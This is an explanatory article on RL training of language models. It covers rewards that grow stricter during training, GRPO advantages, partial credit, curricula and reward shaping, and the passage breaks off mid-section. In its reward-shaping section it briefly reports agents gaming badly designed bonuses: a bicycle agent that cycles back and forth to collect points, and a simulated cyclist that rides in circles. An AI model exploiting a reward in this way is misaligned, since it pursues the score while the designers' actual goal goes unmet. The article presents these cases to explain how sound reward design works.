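# Reward criteria that get stricter during training, and whether they prevent easy partial solutions

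## How a reward trains a model, and why partial credit matters

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a rule gives the response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers of language models use this method after a model has learned to write from large amounts of text, mostly for tasks whose results someone can check, such as mathematics, programming, using software tools and following detailed instructions. The scoring rule usually stays the same throughout training. A tightening schedule instead rewards easy or incomplete responses early in training and sets stricter requirements later. The early leniency is meant to give a weak model something to learn from, and the later strictness is meant to stop it from settling on responses that meet only the easy requirements.

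An instruction might ask a model to describe a hiking boot for a shop's website in fewer than 60 words, begin with the word "Built", and keep the tone warm. A response can meet none, some, or all of these three requirements, and the scoring rule has to assign a score to responses that meet only one or two.

### From response to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write in response to this instruction, and training changes those probabilities. Researchers call the model in training, viewed as this probability distribution, the policy. Sampling means drawing one response from it. Eight samples give eight descriptions of the boot, of which some are 80 words long, some begin with "These", and some are warm.

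A verifier decides whether a response meets a requirement. A few lines of code can check simple requirements, such as a word count or an opening word. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, uses such code for instructions with two to six constraints, and a second language model writes a separate Python check for each constraint. One example instruction asks for three paragraphs of under 40 words each, with the word "therefore" appearing once.

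Scoring the tone of the boot description requires a judge, usually another language model, and a rubric for the judge to follow. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, written so that an evaluator can check each one independently. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the description written in a warm tone?"

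Judges make mistakes. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a judge checking whether a poem avoided alliteration objected to "his heart" until the criterion's author reworded the criterion. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose model's verdicts scored 0.515 for agreement with human experts, where 1 is full agreement. Special training raised the score to 0.728.

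The verdicts must then be combined into one number. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Partial credit grows with the share of requirements met, so a short description that begins with "Built" but reads coldly earns 2/3 under partial credit and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. The gap can be wider, as in an *AdvancedIF* example that asks for hiking recommendations and has seven criteria. The response failed only one, because its headers were bold but not italicized or underlined. It would earn 6/7 under partial credit and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

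### One training step

Most of the work on tightening schedules uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources than an older method, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead draws several responses to the same prompt, uses their average reward as the estimate, and compares each response's reward with that average.

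Suppose the policy writes eight descriptions of the boot. Two meet all three requirements, three meet only two of them, two meet only one, and one meets none. The average reward is 0.58 under partial credit and 0.25 under all-or-nothing scoring. Subtracting the average from each description's reward gives its advantage.

| Requirements met | Number of responses | Partial credit | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
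|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.42 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.25 |

The algorithm then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, with some safeguards against changing the model too much at once. The two rules treat the second row's description, which meets two requirements, differently. Partial credit reinforces it because two is slightly better than this group's average, while all-or-nothing scoring discourages it as much as the description that got everything wrong.

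The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Some later variants leave this out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that when rewards are either 0 or 1 and k of G responses succeed, the update with this division pushes the policy from the failures towards the successes with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G. This equals the standard deviation itself. For a group of eight, the strength is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and 0 when none or all do. Without the division, the strength is the square of the standard deviation, so a lone success counts for less, but an evenly split group still gives the strongest push.

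Under partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge small differences in reward. If seven descriptions meet two requirements and the eighth meets all three, the rewards differ by only a third of a point, but after division the advantages are +2.65 for the eighth and −0.38 for each of the others, the same as under all-or-nothing scoring. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) lists this inflation among GRPO's defects because it can make training unstable. In the boot example, though, it means that partial credit rewards the last requirement as strongly as all-or-nothing scoring would in any group where only that requirement separates the responses.

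### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. A group is silent if all eight descriptions are perfect or if all eight fail. It is also silent if all eight are short, begin with "Built" and are cold, because partial credit gives each of them 2/3.

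For an all-or-nothing reward their frequency is easy to calculate. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, the chance that one sampled response meets every requirement. All G responses succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the share of groups that teach is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The formula is symmetrical: a policy that almost always succeeds gets as little from a prompt as one that almost always fails.

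| Success rate p | Groups of 8 that teach | Groups of 64 that teach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

Larger groups help, but they multiply the compute each step needs, and they cannot help when the policy always fails or always succeeds. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a mid-sized model that had tried each problem 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still give none, and 11% of the problems gave no signal at any group size because the model had solved them in every attempt or in none.

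The usual remedy is to choose prompts more carefully. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *DAPO* (2025) that prompts on which every response succeeds become more common as training goes on, so their system keeps sampling until it has filled each batch with groups of mixed results. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the useful range, so that at least 80% of groups should contain both successes and failures. *Rufus-Air* discards instructions that the policy already passes more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model cannot satisfy in four attempts. None of the three methods changes the scoring rule. They treat a prompt with a 1% success rate as poor training material, whereas someone designing a schedule of increasingly strict criteria would ask whether an easier scoring rule could make that prompt useful.

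### Too strict or too lenient

Success under an all-or-nothing reward quickly becomes rare as requirements are added. Suppose an untrained policy keeps the boot description short 60% of the time, begins it with "Built" 50% of the time and gets the tone right 5% of the time. If these are independent, it meets all three in 1.5% of its responses, and only about 11% of groups of eight responses contain a success it can learn from. A policy that meets each of twenty requirements 80% of the time looks far more capable, but it meets all twenty only about 1% of the time. Instructions with that many requirements are realistic. Those in the benchmark of Mehta and colleagues have 10 to 40 criteria each, and in June 2026 the best model on its leaderboard met all of them on 40.4% of tasks.

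With groups of eight responses, more than half of the groups contain no correct response, and so give no training signal, once the success rate drops below 0.083. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, saw a training run stall in this range. They gave a small programming model varying amounts of practice on worked solutions, then trained each version with GRPO, rewarding only code that passed every test. In the version with the most practice, the success rate on test problems fell from 0.085 to 0.020 between steps 50 and 200 and only partly recovered with later training. A larger model that began between 0.35 and 0.41 improved slightly in every version. However, the long practice had also made the small model's responses nearly identical to one another, so the run is consistent with the arithmetic but doesn't show that a low success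 rate alone caused the stall.

A lenient rule avoids the early lack of training signal. If the reward checked only the length of the boot description, the 60% success rate would make 98% of groups informative from the first step. But the policy would soon learn to keep nearly every description short without learning anything about tone, and at a 99% success rate only 8% of groups would still be informative.

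Partial credit over all three requirements rewards a warm tone from the beginning, but the policy still learns the length and the opening word first. Only about a third of groups contain a warm description at first, and in the others all the differences in reward come from the length and the opening word. If warm descriptions also tend to run long, reinforcing short descriptions makes warmth even rarer, and the groups eventually fill up with descriptions that all earn 2/3.

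*ScopeIF* (2026) notes that all-or-nothing rewards are sparse for complex instructions, while averaged partial scores may add up to more than full compliance is worth. The second problem is greatest when the scoring rule also gives credit for near misses. A description that narrowly misses all three requirements and earns 0.9 for each would then outscore one that meets two perfectly and fails the third. Mehta and colleagues add that partial credit can reward confidently wrong answers. They still defend it because it distinguishes a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15, whereas all-or-nothing scoring gives both zero.

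How much the dilemma matters depends on how often the model succeeds before training. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues trained the same model under three fixed rewards. Before training, it met every criterion on 51.4% of the benchmark's prompts. All-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1%, partial credit to 53.6%, and an equal mixture of the two to a reported 55.7%, although the mixture's scores in the three test categories average only 52.8%. Starting with the strict reward therefore did no harm to a model that already succeeded about half the time, the rate at which the formula gives the strongest signal. Partial credit can also produce complete responses. Mehta and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the share of criteria met, and its rate of full success on the same benchmark rose from 28.2% to 36.6% in a single training run. Neither experiment used a schedule, but each suggests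 that one side of the dilemma is less serious than the arithmetic implies.

The case for tightening the reward during training rests on four premises.

1. Under lenient scoring, policies settle on partial solutions. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified kind of policy that mediocre responses can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. Whether language models get stuck in practice, and how often, is a matter for experiment.

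2. Strict scoring from the start learns too slowly. The formula bears this out for success rates of a few percent and gives no support to it for rates near a half.

3. Moving from lenient to strict scoring avoids both failures. *Planner-R1* (2025) sets out such a schedule for a planning agent: at first the reward reflects the share of constraints that a plan satisfies, then it favours satisfying whole categories of constraints, and in the end only a plan that satisfies everything earns any. For the schedule to be worth the trouble, it also has to beat the best reward that stays fixed.

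4. What the policy learns carries over to unseen instruction types, meaning kinds of requirement that were absent from training. A policy could master word limits and opening words and still fail at requirements it has never practised, which is why Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a test from 58 new types of constraint.

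## What it means to tighten a reward, beside curriculum learning and reward shaping

A tightening schedule is a sequence of reward functions R₁, R₂, …, R_T, one for each step or stage of training, in which later functions are stricter than earlier ones. Each function scores a response to a prompt. The prompts and possible responses stay the same throughout training, and only the scores change.

Strictness depends on how a score compares with full marks, because its absolute size means little. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. If the developer adds the same constant to every reward, the group average rises by that constant and the advantages stay as they were. It therefore helps to rescale each reward function so that the best possible response earns 1 and the worst earns 0. A later function is then stricter than an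 earlier one in either of two cases:

- Fewer responses earn full marks. Every response that earns 1 under the later function also earned 1 under the earlier one, and at least one response has lost its full marks.
- The same responses earn full marks, but falling short pays less. No incomplete response earns more than before, and at least one earns less.

In both cases, at least one response to the same prompt scores lower late in training than it did at the start. A schedule without any such drop may still make training harder, but in some other way.

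### Five ways to tighten

The boot description can illustrate most forms of tightening. It should have fewer than 60 words, begin with "Built" and sound warm. To illustrate the error tolerance, suppose the shop asks for exactly 50 words instead of fewer than 60.

| What changes | Response | Early rule and score | Later rule and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 56 words long | Within 10 words of the target: 1 | Within 5 words of the target: 0 |
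| Shape of the curve | Meets two of three requirements | Share of requirements met: 0.67 | Cube of that share: 0.30 |
| How criteria combine | Meets two of three requirements | Average of the criteria: 0.67 | All criteria required: 0 |
| Number of criteria | Short, begins with "Built", cold | Average of length and opening word: 1 | Average of length, opening word and tone: 0.67 |
| Ratio of two payoffs | Short, begins with "Built", cold | 1 point for length and opening word together, then 1 more for tone: 0.5 | 1 point for length and opening word together, then 4 more for tone: 0.2 |

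With a smaller tolerance or an added criterion, some responses that used to earn full reward no longer do. The other three changes reduce the reward for incomplete responses without changing which responses earn full reward. *Planner-R1* changes how criteria are combined. Its reward starts as the share of constraints satisfied and moves towards rewarding only complete plans.

The distinction matters for silent groups. If all eight descriptions are short, begin with "Built" and are cold, no curve can give them different rewards, because they all meet the same share of the criteria. A new criterion or a smaller tolerance can, provided that the descriptions differ in what the new rule measures.

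When the responses do differ, a sharper curve can change which of them GRPO reinforces. In the earlier group of eight descriptions with mixed results, those that met two requirements scored 0.08 above the average under partial credit and 0.25 below it under the all-or-nothing rule. Squaring the partial-credit scores puts these descriptions exactly at the average, and cubing them puts the descriptions 0.07 below it. By raising the exponent, a designer can therefore turn the policy away from partial solutions gradually.

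Some changes to a reward lower the score of one response and raise the score of another. Suppose a warm description is too long and has the wrong opening word. It scores 0 when the reward averages only length and opening word, but 1/3 once tone is added to the average. The change still counts as tightening because fewer responses can earn full marks, even though some low-scoring responses now earn more. Under an all-or-nothing rule, adding a criterion can't raise any response's score.

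Changing the ratio of points between two requirements does not always make a rule stricter. In the table, a description earns the points for tone only if it has already met the other two requirements. If the rule scored tone separately, raising its value from 1 point to 4 would lower the short, cold description's score from 0.5 to 0.2 and raise an overlong, warm one's from 0.5 to 0.8. This would change the rule's priorities without making it stricter or more lenient overall.

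### Task curricula change the prompts

A task curriculum makes training harder by changing what the model practises on. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined it as a changing mixture of training examples. Let P(z) be the mixture that the model must eventually master, where z is one example, and let W_λ(z) be a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture at stage λ is

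Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z),

with λ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Early on, the weights favour easy examples. No example's weight ever falls, the variety of the mixture keeps growing, and at λ = 1 every weight is 1, so the model trains on the full target mixture.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It trained first on special cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switched to the general shapes. Across 20 random starting points, the network did best when it spent the first half of its 256 allowed passes through the data on the easy shapes. Because this network had seen more examples in total, they also trained one on both sets mixed together from the start. Its errors were still significantly higher, at about the level of a curriculum that switched after 16 passes. The measure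 of error on each image was the same throughout.

A task curriculum for the boot shop would begin with prompts that require only a short description, then add the opening word, then the tone, and would score each response on every requirement in its prompt. A tightening schedule would use the full prompt from the start but score only length at first. Both progress from short descriptions to complete ones, but early in the tightening schedule, a short description with a cold tone earns full marks even though the prompt requires a warm one. The policy may therefore learn to ignore part of its instructions and have to unlearn this later.

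Tightening a reward and curriculum learning share a rationale. Bengio and colleagues compare a curriculum to a continuation method, which is used when a search easily gets stuck at a mediocre answer. The method starts with a smoothed version of the real objective that is easy to optimize, then reduces the smoothing step by step while following the solution. Their curricula approximate this by reweighting examples. Tightening is a more literal version because it changes the objective for each response. However, continuation methods do not guarantee finding the best solution, and researchers have disputed the benefit of starting small for decades. Elman argued in 1993 that it could make otherwise unlearnable material learnable, and Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned this conclusion in 1999.

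Developers can also combine the two methods, which makes it harder to tell which one produced a gain. The lecture notes by Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treat them as separate tools, with one section on curriculum learning and another on reward curricula.

### Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of responses alone

Reward shaping adds reward for intermediate progress. It applies to tasks with multiple steps, where at each step an agent in state s takes an action, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

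Carelessly chosen bonuses can make the wrong behaviour optimal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row before reaching a goal. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. By doing this forever, it collects more points than the goal is worth. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

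The remedy is to charge for lost progress as much as the designer pays for progress made. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the difference between potentials:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here F is the added reward and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. They proved that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The form is also necessary in general, because any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows enough about the task to rule that out. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before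 the designer added anything.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, each potential after the first enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves −Φ(s₀). (If a sequence can end in different states, they all need the same potential, normally zero. Otherwise a remainder is left over.)

This theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change over time:

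F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in the two states. The sum cancels as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). Other researchers had argued that an agent could not settle on a policy until the added reward had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never stopped changing.

A tightening schedule that scores finished responses can't be expressed as a changing potential, so it doesn't inherit this guarantee. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so a potential shifts their totals by the same amount and preserves the gap between any two of them. Tightening changes that gap. A complete boot description scores 1/3 more than a short, cold one under partial credit and 1 more under the all-or-nothing rule, and no choice of Φ can turn 1/3 into 1. In a version of GRPO that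 gives each response a single total score, potential-based shaping would have no effect, because subtracting the group's average removes any amount that all responses share.

Partial credit and shaping therefore treat unfinished work differently. Suppose shaping guides the model as it writes, using a potential of 1/3 for each requirement met so far. Opening with "Built" immediately adds 1/3 to the reward, and if the finished text has a potential of zero, shaping subtracts that 1/3 at the end. Partial credit lets an incomplete response keep the reward for the requirements it met. A schedule that changed only the temporary shaping bonuses would satisfy the theorem of Devlin and Kudenko, but it would not be a tightening schedule in the sense defined above, because no finished response's total reward would ever fall relative to another's.

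### Why the right optimum is not enough

A change that falls outside the theorem may still leave the best policy as it was. The theorem concerns additions that are safe in every task, whereas *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which include more than potential-based additions. For example, boot descriptions that meet all three requirements score highest both before and after the partial credit is cubed. They also still score highest if the reward switches from averaging the requirements to requiring all of them, as long as the policy can write a complete description.

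If complete responses already earn the most under partial credit, a perfect learner would end up writing them without a tightening schedule, so the case for tightening depends on real training being imperfect. Learning algorithms are guaranteed to reach the optimum only under demanding conditions. For Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, one condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A language model that samples eight responses per prompt falls far short of this, and at first most groups of eight contain no warm description to reinforce.

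Research on shaping has long distinguished what an agent should learn from how it learns it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with fixed potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. When several agents learn together, Devlin and Kudenko note that altered exploration can lead the group to a different final combination of policies, although the possible equilibria stay the same. A guarantee about the optimum also does not ensure faster learning. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, although its reward terms were more robust to changes of scale than ordinary ones.

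Schedules that shrink a tolerance or add criteria, by contrast, change the optimum. While the reward depends only on length and the opening word, a cold description scores as well as a warm one, and a policy that meets both criteria with only cold descriptions already earns the full reward. Later stages then have to move the policy away from a solution that was optimal when the policy learned it.

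### Shaping in animal training

The word "shaping" comes from psychology, where its meaning is closer to tightening a reward than to reward shaping. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* says the term first appeared in print in a 1951 article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner on how to teach animals. To teach a dog to hold its head high, Skinner advised picking a horizontal line on the far wall and giving food whenever the dog's head rises above it. Once this happens often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and rewards only movements that reach it. The dog and its possible movements stay the same while the set of rewarded movements shrinks, as it does under a smaller error tolerance. Psychologists call this the method of successive approximations.

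Skinner had first tried shaping by hand in 1943, when he and two students trained a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. He had probably not tried the dog exercise when he published it. A writer from *LOOK* magazine challenged him to prove it worked, and in 1952 Skinner took 20 minutes to train a Dalmatian named Agnes to run up a wall by rewarding jumps towards higher and higher stripes. Peterson cautions that Dalmatians jump readily, and that the stripes may have guided Agnes's jumps as well as helping Skinner judge when to reward her.

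Skinner raised the line by eye. Percentile schedules, which John Platt introduced in 1973, replace the trainer's judgement with a calculation based on the animal's recent behaviour. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, used one to train 30 rats to press a left-hand lever about twelve times before pressing a right-hand one. At first, the rats received food after a third of their attempts, regardless of how often they had pressed, and averaged about three presses. The researchers then rewarded an attempt only if it came closer to twelve than most of the rat's recent attempts. With m recent attempts for comparison and a share w of attempts to reward, an attempt has to beat

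k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

of them. For 24 earlier attempts, all of them too short, and a share of 0.33, k rounds to 17. The average rose to about ten presses, and 29 of the 30 rats came to press about as often as the target required.

Throughout the change, the rats still received food after about a third of their attempts. They pressed more for each pellet, and food generally came less often than before, so the total amount of reward can't explain why their behaviour changed. It changed because of which attempts earned food. The average reward would be useless as a measure of progress under such a schedule, since it stays near a third however much the learner improves.

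A constant success rate is also attractive for GRPO. If each response succeeds independently a third of the time, 96% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The method is harder to apply to language models for two reasons. First, the rats faced the same task each time, whereas a model's recent scores come from prompts of varying difficulty, so a fair comparison would need a separate record for each prompt or kind of prompt. Second, a count of presses can nearly always move a little closer to its target, but the boot description has only four possible scores under partial credit, so ties would be common. Galbicka and colleagues settled ties by rewarding a third of them at random, which keeps the success rate steady but gives a model no information about which response is better.

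Psychologists still use these schedules. *Percentile schedules to shape touchscreen response locations in cynomolgus macaques* (2026) reports five experiments in which monkeys learned to touch a screen closer to or farther from an invisible target. Their only guide was which touches earned a reward.

### Borderline cases

Some training methods resemble tightening without meeting the definition. The simplest, used in incremental constraint curricula, adds constraints to the prompt while still scoring whether the response meets all of them. For example, a short description that doesn't start with "Built" passes when the prompt asks only for brevity and fails when the prompt also asks for that opening word. Its score under either prompt stays the same throughout training. The method is therefore a task curriculum, and its successes are at most indirect evidence for tightening.

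It is less clear whether rewards that compare responses with one another count as tightening. Under GRPO, a response needs a higher score to earn a positive advantage as the policy improves and the group's average rises. A boot description that meets two requirements is slightly above average in the mixed group, but in a later group where six descriptions meet all three requirements and two meet only two, its advantage is −0.25. The reward function hasn't changed, though, and the description earns 0.67 both times. Counting a rising average as tightening would make every successful GRPO run a tightening schedule and the term useless. Still, the example shows that a fixed reward already gives partial solutions negative advantages once complete ones become common, and a tightening schedule has to improve on that.

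When the comparison instead determines the reward itself, as in a percentile schedule, the same attempt can earn full marks early in training and nothing later. Such a reward tightens as the learner improves and loosens if the learner gets worse, so whether a run counts as tightening depends on how the learner's performance changed.

A bonus that fades out can go in either direction, depending on which responses receive it. Suppose that a complete boot description earns 1 and that any description under 60 words earns a bonus of 0.5, which shrinks to zero during training. A short but otherwise faulty description starts at a third of full marks and ends at nothing, so the reward has tightened. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, fade out a bonus of another kind. When training a model on mathematics problems, they sometimes put a worked example in front of the problem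 to guide it. In one variant of their method, a correct answer that the model wrote with this help earns

1 + α(1 − t/T),

where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α is 1. An unaided correct answer always earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. At the start, then, an unaided correct answer is worth half as much as a guided one, and by the end they are worth the same. More answers earn full marks at the end than at the beginning, so by the definition this reward loosens, although it also withdraws a form of early help.

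Finally, a reward can keep changing without becoming stricter or more lenient overall. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models to answer health questions and sorted the rubric's criteria into five classes, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality. Each training stage scored answers on only one class, so a complete but inaccurate answer does well in one stage and badly in another. This rotation beat a fixed weighted average of all the criteria at each of four model sizes. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.716 with rotation and 0.690 with the fixed average, averaged over five training runs. Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to larger differences in reward between responses, which averaging over many criteria tends to reduce.

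This result makes experiments on tightening harder to interpret. If a schedule of increasingly strict rewards beats a fixed reward, the increasing strictness may be the cause, but the improvement may also come from emphasizing different things at different times. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would also need to run the same stages in reverse or shuffled order.

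## Why policies settle on easy partial solutions

A policy can stop improving at a partial solution even when a complete one gets a higher reward. Shang and colleagues explain this by tracking how training shifts probability between responses.

### How a likely response crowds out a better one

In a softmax policy, every response y has a number θ(y), called its logit. The policy turns logits into probabilities:

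π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses z. Raising one logit makes that response more likely and all the others less likely.

Shang and colleagues consider a single prompt and let training follow the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. If training can adjust each logit separately, each one changes at the rate

dθ(y)/dt = π(y) A(y),

where A(y) is the response's advantage over the policy's average reward. A rare response has a small π(y), so its logit grows slowly however good it is. A common response with a smaller advantage can grow much faster.

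Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 0.01, while a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has probability 0.3. Another 69 responses each earn −1 and have probability 0.01. The average reward is −0.44. If the mediocre response also earned −1, the average would be −0.98.

| Response | Probability | Advantage if mediocre earns 0.8 | Logit growth | Advantage if mediocre earns −1 | Logit growth |
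|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | +1.44 | +0.0144 | +1.98 | +0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | +1.24 | +0.372 | −0.02 | −0.006 |
| Each of the others | 0.01 | −0.56 | −0.0056 | −0.02 | −0.0002 |

A response becomes more likely only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth rate of all the logits. When the mediocre response gets a reward of 0.8, that average is 0.108, while the best response's logit grows at 0.0144. The best response therefore becomes less likely at first, by about 9% per unit of training time, even though it has the largest advantage. When the mediocre response gets a reward of −1, the best response becomes more likely from the start, by about 2% per unit of time.

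Scoring a nearly right response as badly as a useless one is a mistake by ordinary standards, but Shang and colleagues call it a beneficial error because it keeps the policy away from the mediocre response. An all-or-nothing reward makes this error deliberately. It can look like the poorer choice at first because its variance is only 0.04, compared with 0.70 for a reward that gives partial credit. Reward variance is a common measure of how much signal training has to work with. But the variance of the partial-credit reward collapses later, as the policy comes to write little except the mediocre response.

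Reducing the partial credit helps little unless the reduction is large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mediocre response in this example has a positive advantage if it earns more than 0.014, and the best response loses probability at first if the mediocre one earns more than about 0.17. Cubing the score of a response that meets two of three requirements lowers it from 0.67 to 0.30, which is still above both thresholds.

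### What the theorem proves

The main theorem compares how long the policy takes to come close to the best possible average reward when the mediocre response earns its true, middling score and when it earns as little as the worst ones. For any delay T, the policy takes at least T longer with the true score if the best response starts out rare enough.

The proof assumes separately adjustable logits, exact gradients, one best response, one mediocre response and an equally low reward for everything else. If the best response starts with probability p, training takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) when the mediocre response gets a middling score, and at most another constant times p^(−1) when it gets a low score. The gap between these times grows without limit as p shrinks.

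The theorem's full conditions are narrower than this summary suggests. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad responses must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best response must start with a probability below about one in a million. The policy therefore writes the mediocre response at least 92% of the time before training begins, compared with 30% in the worked example. With these rewards and a target average of 0.9, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when p falls below roughly 10^−78, and no training run would sample a response that rare. The theorem proves that the delay has no upper limit, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a real policy would be stuck.

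The simulations that accompany the theorem use five responses with the same three reward levels. The best response starts with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, and the mediocre one with 50%. When the mediocre response earned 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stagnated, but when it earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best response. The delay was longer when the best response was rarer at the start. Training on sampled responses instead of exact gradients produced the same pattern.

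Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, argue that a policy stays near a mediocre response once it gets there because worse responses lower the average reward, which keeps the mediocre one's advantage positive. In their worked example, the worse responses start out 69 times as likely as the best one, and the mediocre response keeps its advantage until they are together less than a ninth as likely as the best one. Mei and Osband also simulated three responses worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy moved toward the middle response and needed over 7,000 iterations to escape. When they changed the update so that rare, below-average responses hardly affect it, the policy escaped much faster, which supports their diagnosis. Their proof of faster escape may not hold when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural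 network, but the method still helped a small network learn to classify images of digits.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes it somewhat easier for a policy to leave an easy partial solution. If seven of eight sampled responses are equally mediocre, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38 when the eighth is worse and −0.38 when the eighth is the best response. Because these advantages are equal in size, the policy starts to leave the mediocre response once it samples the best response more often than the worse ones. This can't happen if it never samples the best response.

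### When learning one response helps with another

In a language model, training on one response also changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each response a list of features, and they measure the similarity s(z, y) of two responses by the inner product of their features. The rule for logits becomes

dθ(y)/dt = Σ π(z) A(z) s(z, y),

where the sum again runs over all responses, including y itself. The earlier rule is the special case in which every response has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with all others.

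If the best and mediocre responses in the worked example have a similarity of 0.5, reinforcing the mediocre one also adds 0.186 to the growth rate of the best one's logit. That logit then grows at a rate of 0.20, faster than the average of 0.11, so the best response gains probability from the start. With a similarity of −0.5, its logit would instead fall at a rate of 0.17.

Shang and colleagues proved that negative similarity between the mediocre and best responses lengthens the delay. From some starting points, the policy never gets past the mediocre reward, even though some parameters would make it write the best response almost every time. They also proved that with positive similarity, under certain conditions on the features, the mediocre response doesn't delay training. If the two responses are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because scoring the mediocre response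 low also suppresses the best one, and the policy never reaches it.

A short, cold description of the boot that begins with "Built" has two of the three required properties of a complete description, so one might expect the similarity between them to be positive. But the two could also differ in ways that affect the model more, for example if its warm descriptions come from a chatty style that tends to run long. The theory does not predict which case applies to a given language model.

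### Pairs of constraints in a language model

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints to each. The constraints came from IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' test of new constraint types. One pair they used required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and every word to be on its own line.

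They trained the model on each pair with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt. One reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other was all-or-nothing. Neither reward checked whether the response answered the original prompt, so "fully correct" here means only that a response met both constraints.

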